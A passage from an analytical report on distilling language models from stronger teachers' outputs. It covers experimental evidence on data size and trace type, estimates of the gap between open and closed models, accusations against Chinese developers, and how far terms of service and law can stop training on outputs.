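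The success of reinforcement learning seems to have depended on model size. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models wrote longer answers but tended to repeat themselves. The method began to work at 32 billion parameters, though the threshold is not strict, since a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics later improved too. A developer with a very large model can let it learn from its own attempts, but one with a small model may have no good alternative to training on a stronger model's outputs.

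### How many examples does it take?

A model can improve substantially after training on only 1,000 of a stronger model's outputs. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions and had a Gemini model write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed questions that Qwen models could solve, then chose 1,000 that covered many subjects and tended to need long reasoning. Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the student model's score on AIME, a math competition, from 8 to 15 out of 30. The score rose to 17 when the researchers kept the model reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

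The choice of questions mattered a great deal. A student trained on 1,000 chosen examples scored 50.0 per cent, while one trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7. A student trained on all 59,000 scored 53.3, only slightly higher than the one trained on the chosen set. Because the test had only 30 problems, the confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points in favour of the chosen set to 20 points in favour of the full one. R1's student scored far higher than s1 and trained on 800 times as many examples, but it also had a different teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could ever match its score.

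Other experiments suggest more data helps, though at a decreasing rate in mathematics. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), a Qwen student scored 67.0 per cent on MATH-500 after 5,000 queries to its teacher, 77.6 after 10,000 and 80.8 after 15,000. At GPT-5.4 mini's prices, 10,000 queries cost $173.

Programming seems to need far more examples. NVIDIA reports in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) that its student models' coding scores kept rising as it increased the number of examples from 25,000 to 736,000. The largest gains came from adding harder problems.

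These numbers make it hard to interpret the counts of exchanges in the laboratories' accusations. Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February 2026, but that was 150 times the number of examples used to train s1. A small, well-chosen collection could improve a student more than a much larger one that repeats what the student can already do.

### What the student already knew

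A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore suggest that Qwen's pre-training had already included large amounts of reasoning, and that the traces only activated an existing ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the success of training on 1,000 examples. The experiment alone does not prove this explanation, but several other findings are consistent with it.

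Traces need not be correct to be useful. An automatic grader judged only 53.6 per cent of s1's training solutions correct. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites studies in which the logical structure of a trace mattered more than whether its content was true. Errors in nearly half the traces should do serious damage if students are learning mathematical facts from them, but less if students are learning habits, such as checking a result and trying another approach.

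A more direct test is to let the student try each problem many times before any distillation. If it solves a problem on 3 of 48 attempts, it already has the necessary ability but uses it unreliably, and training could raise its first-attempt success without adding a new ability. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found this pattern in small students. Distillation raised every student's average first-attempt score, but on every test that score stayed at or below the share of problems the original student had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts.

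The exception was one 4-billion-parameter student on AIME 2026, the hardest test. When given many attempts, it also solved clearly more problems than it had before distillation, so distillation had probably taught it something it previously could not do. Even when distillation only makes a model more reliable, the gain is valuable, because a user who cannot check 48 answers needs the first one to be right.

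Factual knowledge is harder to activate, since a fact either was in the model's training data or was not. DeepSeek's smallest student beat GPT-4o on AIME by almost 20 points but trailed it on the GPQA science questions, 33.8 per cent to 49.9. Larger students did better on science, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored highest of the six with 65.2 per cent, although the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student did slightly better on AIME. A plausible explanation is that the larger model had room for more scientific knowledge, but DeepSeek did not test this.

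### Full reasoning, summaries and bare answers

The gain also depends on how much of the teacher's reasoning the training data includes. *The Distillation Game* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as teachers for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the student scored 0.8 per cent before training and 3.4 per cent after training on questions and bare answers. With the teachers' reasoning included, it scored between 52 and 55 per cent, depending on the teacher. On MATH, a harder collection, its score rose from 1 per cent to 11 per cent with bare answers and to between 12 and 16 per cent with reasoning. Summaries of the reasoning helped, but less than the full reasoning.

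Training on a stronger model's answers without the working can make a student model worse. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH-500 fell from 68.4 to 31.4 per cent after this kind of training, probably because such examples teach a model to answer at once, and most models need to write out intermediate steps to solve a hard problem.

The disadvantage of training on summaries instead of full traces may be temporary. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained one copy of a base model on full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, and another on material reconstructed from summaries. The two copies performed about equally well after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning had evidently prepared both well enough to learn the rest through reinforcement learning. An experiment that stops after fine-tuning can therefore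 exaggerate how much a distiller loses when a provider hides the full trace.

### A scaling law for distillation

Developers use "scaling laws" to predict how good a model will be from its size and the amount of training data. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out such a law for students. Most of the group worked at Apple. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts real text better. Their formula for the student's loss is

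Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/Nₛ^α + B/Dₛ^β)^γ

where Lₜ is the teacher's loss, Nₛ is the number of parameters in the student, and Dₛ is the number of tokens in its distillation data. L₀ is the loss that the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of data. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The formula predicts the student's loss to within about 1 per cent.

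The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more data, so an infinitely large student with unlimited data would match its teacher. The two factors before it depend on the teacher and grow as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

This explains why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small student's loss is its teacher's loss plus a penalty. If the teacher's loss is 2.4 and the penalty is 0.2, the student's loss is 2.6. A better teacher, with a loss of 2.2, raises the penalty to 0.3, but the student still improves to 2.5. A teacher with a loss of 2.1 might raise the penalty to 0.45, which would put the student at 2.55, so the middle teacher is best for this student. A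 larger student can make use of a better teacher, and the ideal teacher's loss falls steadily as the student grows. The teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss.

*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports a small trial in which replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the teacher of a 7-billion-parameter student raised the student's average mathematics score only from 80.6 to 81.0 per cent. The trial used one training run for each teacher, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

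Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation is the better use of computing power. If a developer must first train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training is always better. If a suitable teacher already exists, distillation is better up to a certain amount of computing power or data, beyond which ordinary training catches up. That threshold is higher for larger students. A company that distills Claude or GPT is in the second, more favourable position because the model's owner has already paid to train it.

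The law makes it likely that the student's size and the teacher's quality matter together, but nobody can use its constants to calculate what Qwen gained from Claude, because the experiments tested a different kind of distillation. The students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities, which an API customer does not receive. They also learned during pre-training, on ordinary English web pages, whereas companies mostly use closed models' outputs in post-training to teach particular skills.

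### Distilling coding agents

Several of the campaigns that Anthropic reported targeted agentic skills. For these skills, each training example is a trajectory, a record of everything the teacher did and saw during one task. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared four teachers on this kind of work. The researchers turned questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow into command-line tasks and kept 8,100 that all four teachers had solved. They then trained two Qwen3 students on each teacher's trajectories and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of command-line tasks.

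| Teacher | Teacher's own score (%) | Average turns per trajectory | 8-billion student (%) | 32-billion student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Student models learned least from the best problem-solver and most from the worst. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how openly each teacher checks its work. DeepSeek-V3.2 often looked at a file before changing it and inspected the result afterwards, whereas Claude went almost straight to the solution. By their count, 13.4 per cent of DeepSeek's actions followed a relevant inspection, compared with 2.5 per cent of Claude's. When they removed relevant inspections from the material that the 32-billion-parameter student learned to imitate, its score fell from 20.6 to 17.2 per cent.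 Removing the same number of turns at random lowered it only to 19.1 per cent.

Even DeepSeek's failed attempts were useful as training data. The larger student scored 16.1 per cent after training on 2,500 of them, slightly more than after training on 8,100 of Claude's successful attempts. The smaller student scored only 3.5 per cent after training on the failed attempts, so a model apparently needs some ability of its own to learn from flawed examples.

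The experiment shows that a teacher's test score is a bad measure of what a small student will learn from it, but not that Claude is a poor teacher in general. The researchers used only tasks that every teacher had solved. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out a stronger model's main advantage, which is that it can demonstrate tasks the others cannot do. A distiller could also ask Claude to show its checks, and a larger student might not need to see them.

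Choosing good trajectories matters here too. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports that models trained on 1,800 carefully selected trajectories scored up to 10.8 points higher than models trained the usual way, on every attempt that passes the tests.

Students trained on larger collections have become quite capable. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the 32-billion-parameter student in *SWE-Dev* (2025) solved 36.6 per cent, about 30 points more than its base model. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) reported a score of 61.7 per cent for a student trained on trajectories from a collection of more than 200,000, generated by two open models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. Base models also improved between the two papers, so the trajectories do not account for the whole difference between the two scores.

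### Can a student pass its teacher?

Gudibande and colleagues expected the teacher's ability to be a rough upper limit for the student, and later research often repeats this claim. It is usually true when the student only imitates the teacher. On AIME, all of R1's students scored below R1, and s1 scored below the Gemini model that taught it, which scored 60 per cent.

But a student can sometimes outperform its teacher. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1 per cent over six tests, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 73.8. The method was a refined form of on-policy distillation, which API customers cannot use because it needs the teacher's score for every token. With the standard form, the same student averaged about 10 points lower, well below the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues also saw some students reach a lower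 loss than their teachers. Their formula adds only positive terms to the teacher's loss, so it must be slightly wrong for those cases.

A more practical way for developers to surpass the teacher is to continue training with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA did this with Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter model derived from Meta's largest Llama 3.1. It first fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces from R1 and other open teachers, then applied reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and science problems. NVIDIA calls this second stage crucial for surpassing the teacher, and the finished model outperformed R1 overall. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer whether or not the teacher could have found it. A company that distills a closed model therefore doesn't have to stay behind it, provided it can also afford large-scale reinforcement learning.

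### From small students to frontier-sized models

The experiments suggest that a student model can learn style and working habits from relatively few examples. A few thousand can teach it to reason at length, and trajectories can teach it to inspect files before changing them. Broad programming skill takes hundreds of thousands of examples. Factual knowledge comes mainly from the student's own pre-training, although a developer can add it for narrow subjects. A frontier-sized student should easily learn the abilities that take few examples, but it may also be able to acquire them without a stronger model's outputs.

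Some results suggest that larger student models gain less. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), distillation raised a 0.6-billion-parameter student's score by 4.3 points on a mathematics test and 3.7 on a programming test. A 4-billion-parameter student gained nothing in mathematics and 1.8 points in programming, and an 8-billion-parameter student lost a point in mathematics and gained 0.6 in programming. The 4-billion-parameter student had started at only 48 per cent in mathematics, so it still had plenty of room to improve. Similarly, the 7-billion-parameter student in *DistillGuard* gained almost nothing from a 14-billion-parameter teacher, even when trained on the teacher's full working.

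These declines may have less to do with the student's size than with how far it trails its teacher. A student of any size has little to learn from a teacher that is only slightly better. A large open model that trails Claude by a few months has little to gain on most tasks, but it could still gain a lot on those where Claude is clearly ahead. The scaling law also gives a reason to expect more from larger students, since they can use better teachers and benefit from them for longer.

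Llama-Nemotron Ultra is the closest of these examples to a frontier-sized student, and after distillation it could compete with its teacher. But NVIDIA did not publish a version trained with reinforcement learning and without the teacher's traces, so the result does not show how much the teacher contributed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the result of distillation also depends partly on how much computing power the distiller has for training the student. The same million exchanges may therefore help Alibaba more than a start-up.

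Only Anthropic has described experiments aimed directly at the disputed campaigns. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it found in its own research that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding, data analysis and logical reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It also found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. That would make sense if student models mainly learn general habits of reasoning and apply them to knowledge they already have.

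The claim is plausible, but it is too vague to show how much Chinese developers gained. Anthropic did not publish the size of the uplift, the number of exchanges, the training method, or the name and size of the student. "Fewer than those harvested" could mean a thousand exchanges or many millions, since the counts in the same report range from 400,000 to 151 million. Anthropic also did not say what it compared the distilled model with. A large gain over a base model with no further training would be unsurprising, but a large gain over the same model after the best available training without Claude would be strong evidence that closed teachers matter. DeepSeek made roughly that second comparison with a 32-billion-parameter model in January 2025, but nobody has published one for a student near the frontier.

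## How much of open models' progress comes from closed teachers?

Nobody has measured how much of open models' progress comes from closed teachers. A US official has called distillation the main reason Chinese models came close to American ones, while several researchers consider it one cause among others. The evidence weakly supports the researchers' view. Closed teachers probably save Chinese developers much computing power, but it is much less clear that those developers would be far behind without them.

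### How far behind are open models?

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from about three months to about ten, depending mostly on the tests. The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the best open models an average of three months, or 7 points, behind the best closed ones. For the first five months of 2026, the averages were four months and 8 points.

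The conversion from points to months is rough. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but other closed developers reached some of the scores in between before OpenAI did. The scores are also uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, but their confidence intervals overlap.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, found a larger gap. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and estimated its ability with a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method assumes that model i solves task j with probability

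pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should therefore solve it about 93 per cent of the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

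DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, and the choice of tests seems to explain the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, V4 scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44 and 78. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 benchmarks, also found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it will handle unfamiliar work.

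The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes another combined index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses it to compare each open model's release date with the date when a closed model first reached the same score. By this method, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched GPT-5.4's score. The method doesn't measure the gap to the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, which scored 9 points higher than GLM-5.2.

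Open models trail further on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in computer security and about seven months in reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the security lag at four to seven months.

On the general indexes, open models have mostly kept pace with closed ones since early 2025 without narrowing the gap much. SCSP's approximate readings from a chart of the Epoch index put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 in November 2025. SCSP also gives later scores of 158 for Kimi K3 and 163 for Claude Fable 5, a gap of 5. General estimates of the lag since October 2025 have stayed between three and four months,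 including Raschka's 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026. The estimates use different methods, so a difference of a few weeks means little.

### Is distillation the main reason?

The US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, does not name the three sources. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, similarly found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

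According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek used distillation to train R1, that Moonshot used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and that Alibaba distilled several Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen. Even if these allegations are true, they do not show how good the models would have been without closed teachers.

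The timing doesn't fit the official's claim well. In SCSP's figures, the gap narrowed mostly between September 2023 and January 2025, but the agencies trace the campaigns back only to "at least late 2024". Developers had trained on ChatGPT's answers before then, although experiments from 2023 suggest that this mainly taught their models to imitate its style. Since R1, Anthropic's published counts have risen from 16 million exchanges to about 190 million, while the gap has stayed roughly the same.

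Supporters of the claim can reply that the gap would have grown without distillation. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* notes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. It argues that a regular cycle, in which Chinese developers distill each new American model and then release their own, explains this better than independent innovation would.

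But other causes could produce a steady lag. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, and simply knowing that such a model was possible may have helped them. A stable ratio between open and closed developers' computing power could have the same effect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively favours that explanation.

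### Distillation as a substitute for computing power

The same essay contains the best argument that distillation matters a great deal. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A developer with so much less to spend can try to keep up by inventing better methods, copying other people's, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI doubts that invention favours poorer developers, because testing new methods takes computing power, and copying helps rich developers as well as poor ones. Of the three, only distillation clearly helps followers more than leaders.

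Epoch AI guesses, on weak evidence, that distillation can let a developer get several times more out of its computing power, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it. Its evidence includes Olmo 3, an American open model that outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Olmo 3's developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation alone accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens.

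Access to a strong teacher is not enough by itself. OpenAI could have used any of its own models as teachers for gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. The model scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, while an Alibaba model released 11 days earlier and trained with about the same computing power scored 146. The confidence intervals overlap, and OpenAI may not have wanted to give away the best open model it could make, but the comparison suggests that Alibaba's engineers contributed a lot themselves.

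Beren (2026) goes further in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* and calls the effect of distillation oversold. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills other models. In Beren's view, a teacher's answers mainly prepare a student for reinforcement learning, which brings the big improvements. Without a teacher, a developer could let its model try each problem many times, fine-tune it on the successful attempts and repeat. Beren says this works but uses computing power somewhat inefficiently. A developer could also hire Chinese experts to write examples, which would be slower and more expensive than asking a model.

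These two views are partly compatible. Beren thinks developers could replace closed teachers by spending more computing power or money, and Epoch AI says Chinese developers lack computing power. Beren also argues that the hard part of reinforcement learning is building varied tasks and reliable graders, but Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to create such tasks. Beren's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that copied answers matter than to doubt that access to Claude matters.

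### Lambert's estimate and the replies

Much of the debate refers back to Nathan Lambert's essay in Interconnects, which responded to Anthropic's accusations of February 2026. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were probably the work of a small team and would have a negligible effect on its next model. Moonshot and MiniMax had collected far more exchanges, which Lambert estimated at 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That was enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. By comparison, Olmo 3, which Lambert helped to build, used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. Lambert did not expect that anyone could easily express the benefit in months.

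CNAS used Lambert's token estimate to argue the opposite. It pointed out that even divided among three companies, the total was far larger than the 6.4 billion tokens Epoch AI had estimated for R1's supervised fine-tuning data. Wildeford and Bearman acknowledged in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that the size of the benefit was "unclear and disputed", but still recommended sanctions. A reader complained that they had described an existential threat to the industry while admitting that nobody knew how large its effect was.

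Another objection, from a reader of Lambert's essay, is that Chinese developers publish their models and explain their methods, so American companies can learn from them too. The size of the gap therefore depends on what each side borrows from the other, and distillation is only part of that exchange.

Later in 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that distillation was happening during reinforcement learning and becoming more important. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, replied that developers could not afford to use a model as expensive as Fable this way, and that it would not help much. Reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance, so distillation can contribute less. Lambert thought closed teachers were still most useful when a developer entered a new field, such as a kind of physics problem on which American models were far ahead.

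### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them, but warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined, scored and used to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans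 for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such teams.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and reuse it in training. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through the economy, but contain no instruction for companies to use American models.

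The review shows that distillation from American models is common and that many researchers have been open about it. It is weaker evidence about the best Chinese models, because the three projects used either a small collection of examples or a small student model, and GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper appeared. But companies have little reason to publish how they obtained forbidden data for a flagship model, so public documents may omit the most important cases.

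### How much text did the distillers collect?

Laboratories report the number of exchanges, but developers measure training data in tokens. The table below converts exchanges into tokens, assuming that each exchange produced 5,000 tokens of output, half of Lambert's lower figure. The tokens are priced at $50 per million, the output price Bochinski gave for Anthropic's top model in mid-2026.

For comparison, the table uses the pre-training of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Epoch AI estimates that training this model took 4.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each active parameter, and the model uses 22 billion of its parameters for any one token. Its training data therefore came to about

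4.8 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 22 × 10⁹) ≈ 36 trillion tokens.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Output tokens | Share of 36 trillion | Cost at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February 2026 report | 150,000 | 0.75 billion | 0.002% | $37,500 |
| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | 23 million | 115 billion | 0.3% | $5.8 million |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 755 billion | 2.1% | $38 million |

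On these assumptions, Alibaba's exchanges contained about 2 per cent as much text as a pre-training run, but 38 times as much as Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. If each exchange had 25,000 tokens, Lambert's upper figure, they would contain 3.8 trillion tokens, about a tenth as many as a pre-training run.

The costs are rough estimates because many of the exchanges were with other Claude models at other prices, and resellers may not charge the list price. The table also leaves out input tokens, which coding agents send in large numbers. If each of Alibaba's exchanges included 20,000 input tokens at $10 per million, the bill would rise by $30 million.

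CNAS puts the cost of a large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, so by these estimates Alibaba's campaign would have been a significant but affordable expense for a company of its size. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost less than half the annual salary of one of its junior researchers, which Epoch AI estimates at $100,000 to $200,000. This is consistent with Lambert's guess that a small team was experimenting.

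Neither tokens nor dollars measure how much a student learned. The s1 experiment showed that a thousand well-chosen examples can teach nearly as much as 59,000 unselected ones. A developer that uses Claude to clean data may use many tokens to produce a few good ones. A grade may be a single number and still influence what a model learns from a long attempt. Agentic work also spreads one task over many exchanges. If a typical task took 20 steps, 151 million exchanges would contain only about 7.5 million tasks. That is still a lot, since Lambert says fine-tuning datasets have typically had around a million prompts.

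### Do the heaviest distillers make the best models?

The companies that distill the most do not have the best models, though one might expect them to if distillation were the main cause of progress. Moonshot made Kimi K3, the Chinese model that SCSP compares with Claude Fable 5, yet Anthropic attributed less than a sixth as many exchanges to Moonshot as to Alibaba. Three earlier models from different companies, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, were released between December 2025 and February 2026 and scored within about half a point of one another on Epoch AI's index.

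But Anthropic's counts for Alibaba begin on 22 April, after Alibaba had released Qwen 3.5 Plus in February 2026 and Qwen 3.6 Plus at the end of March. Anthropic says Claude's outputs helped train both models, so Alibaba must have used earlier exchanges, and nobody has published how many.

Even perfect counts would not show how much distillation helps, because a weaker developer has more reason to distill. Suppose one company could reach 150 points alone and gains 2 from distillation, while another could reach 144 alone but distills more and gains 5. The second company benefits more, but its model still scores lower, at 149 points against 152. The same selection effect could hide a real benefit in the actual figures. The ranking is evidence against the idea that volume alone determines quality, but it is little help in estimating how much any one company gained.

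### What evidence could separate the causes?

The cleanest test would be to train a Chinese flagship model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the data nor the base model, and each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It recommends smaller controlled experiments and more attention to what Chinese developers say. A Fudan University researcher has urged Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread, but such statements do not measure how much distillation helps.

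A model's strengths and weaknesses may also hint at how much it learned from closed models. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models at offensive computer security, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the weakness. Closed models often refuse such requests, so a distiller would have trouble learning these skills from them. But open models are also about seven months behind on furniture assembly, which no closed provider has a reason to block. A simpler explanation for uneven abilities, from CNAS, is that developers with limited resources concentrate on the most commercially useful skills.

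Release dates can rule out some teachers. Moonshot presented K3 about five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5, and Lambert concluded that Fable probably had no effect on it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who also saw no good evidence for the accusation, some of whom credited K3's technical innovations. Five weeks might be enough for a late round of fine-tuning, but most of K3's ability must have come from earlier work, possibly including training on older Claude models.

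The restrictions may provide the most informative test. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies. If so, Moonshot and Z.ai should fall behind Alibaba once they lose access. But Washington announced tighter chip restrictions in November 2026, and a chip shortage could also hurt smaller companies most, so it is hard to tell whether the delays reported that autumn came from lost access or from a lack of chips. Comparing different skills within one company would be more informative. A chip shortage should slow progress on all of them, while losing Claude should most hurt the skills the company had been distilling.

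## Can terms of service and the law stop a competitor from training on outputs?

Terms of service and the law can stop a competitor only to a limited extent. A closed provider's terms let it close a distiller's account, but they bind only the people who agreed to them, and American copyright law probably does not protect a model's answers. Fraud law fits the reported campaigns better, but most of the likely defendants are in China. No frontier laboratory appears to have sued an open-model developer for distillation. The US government spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese companies and threatening sanctions, but it does not appear to have imposed any for distillation by early December.

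### What the terms forbid

AI companies banned competitors from training on their outputs well before they accused anyone in China of doing so. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Princeton computer scientist Henderson and Stanford law professor Lemley collected the clauses that the main developers used in 2023 and 2024.

| Provider | Date of terms | What the user may not do |
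|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| Anthropic | May 2024 | develop products or services that "supplant or compete with" Anthropic's, including by training AI models |
| Google (Gemini API) | May 2024 | develop models that compete with Google's services, or try to replicate the underlying models |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | July 2024 | create, train or improve any other AI service, directly or indirectly |
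| Meta (Llama 2, an open model) | July 2023 | use Llama or its output to improve any other large language model |
| Meta (Llama 3.1, an open model) | July 2024 | no such ban, but the names of derivative models must begin with "Llama" |

OpenAI and Anthropic still had restrictions of this kind in November 2026, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. OpenAI's ban had exceptions, and Anthropic's applied to training a competing system without permission.

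The reach of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clauses depends on what "compete" means. A bank that uses GPT's answers to train a model for sorting its own post does not compete with OpenAI. Moonshot, which sells a general assistant and a coding model, clearly does. A university that trains a chatbot and publishes the weights is harder to classify, because it sells nothing, yet it gives people a free alternative to ChatGPT. Microsoft's clause covers every other AI service, whether or not it competes with Copilot.

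OpenAI's 2023 terms also banned automatically extracting data "except as permitted through the API". But a distiller with an API account uses the permitted route, so this clause adds little to the ban on competing models.

Closing accounts is the only penalty providers regularly use. In their December 2024 article, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sued for damages or an injunction, even though users constantly broke the terms of service.

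### Whom the terms bind

Most American courts hold a website's users to its terms if the site displayed them clearly. Anthropic easily meets this standard because nobody can open a Claude account without accepting the terms. A developer whose employees open accounts has therefore probably agreed to the terms, whatever names they gave.

A developer can buy a model's answers from someone else without accepting the terms of service itself. Suppose a reseller in Singapore opens an account, accepts Anthropic's terms and sells access to a thousand programmers. It saves their requests and Claude's replies, then sells the logs to a Chinese AI company. The reseller has broken its contract with Anthropic, but the AI company never agreed to one. Henderson and Lemley write that the terms do not "run with" the output, so they do not bind a third party that obtains the text later.

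*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes resellers that offer Claude in China at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price and cover part of the discount by selling their users' logs to model developers. SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought Claude conversations from data vendors, may have been such a buyer. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct distillation may be fairly simple to stop, but that it is much harder to prevent developers from buying other people's conversations.

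Providers have even less control over text that users post on the open web. In *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's claim that a data company had breached its terms by scraping Facebook and Instagram. The terms did not apply because the company had collected public pages without logging in. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would struggle to enforce its terms against a developer that found ChatGPT's answers on ordinary web pages, as DeepSeek says it did.

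Even a distiller that accepted the terms has a defence. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims, including contract claims. Courts in some parts of the United States will not enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows, though courts elsewhere are more willing to. A judge might also refuse to enforce a ban on competing models because it restricts competition.

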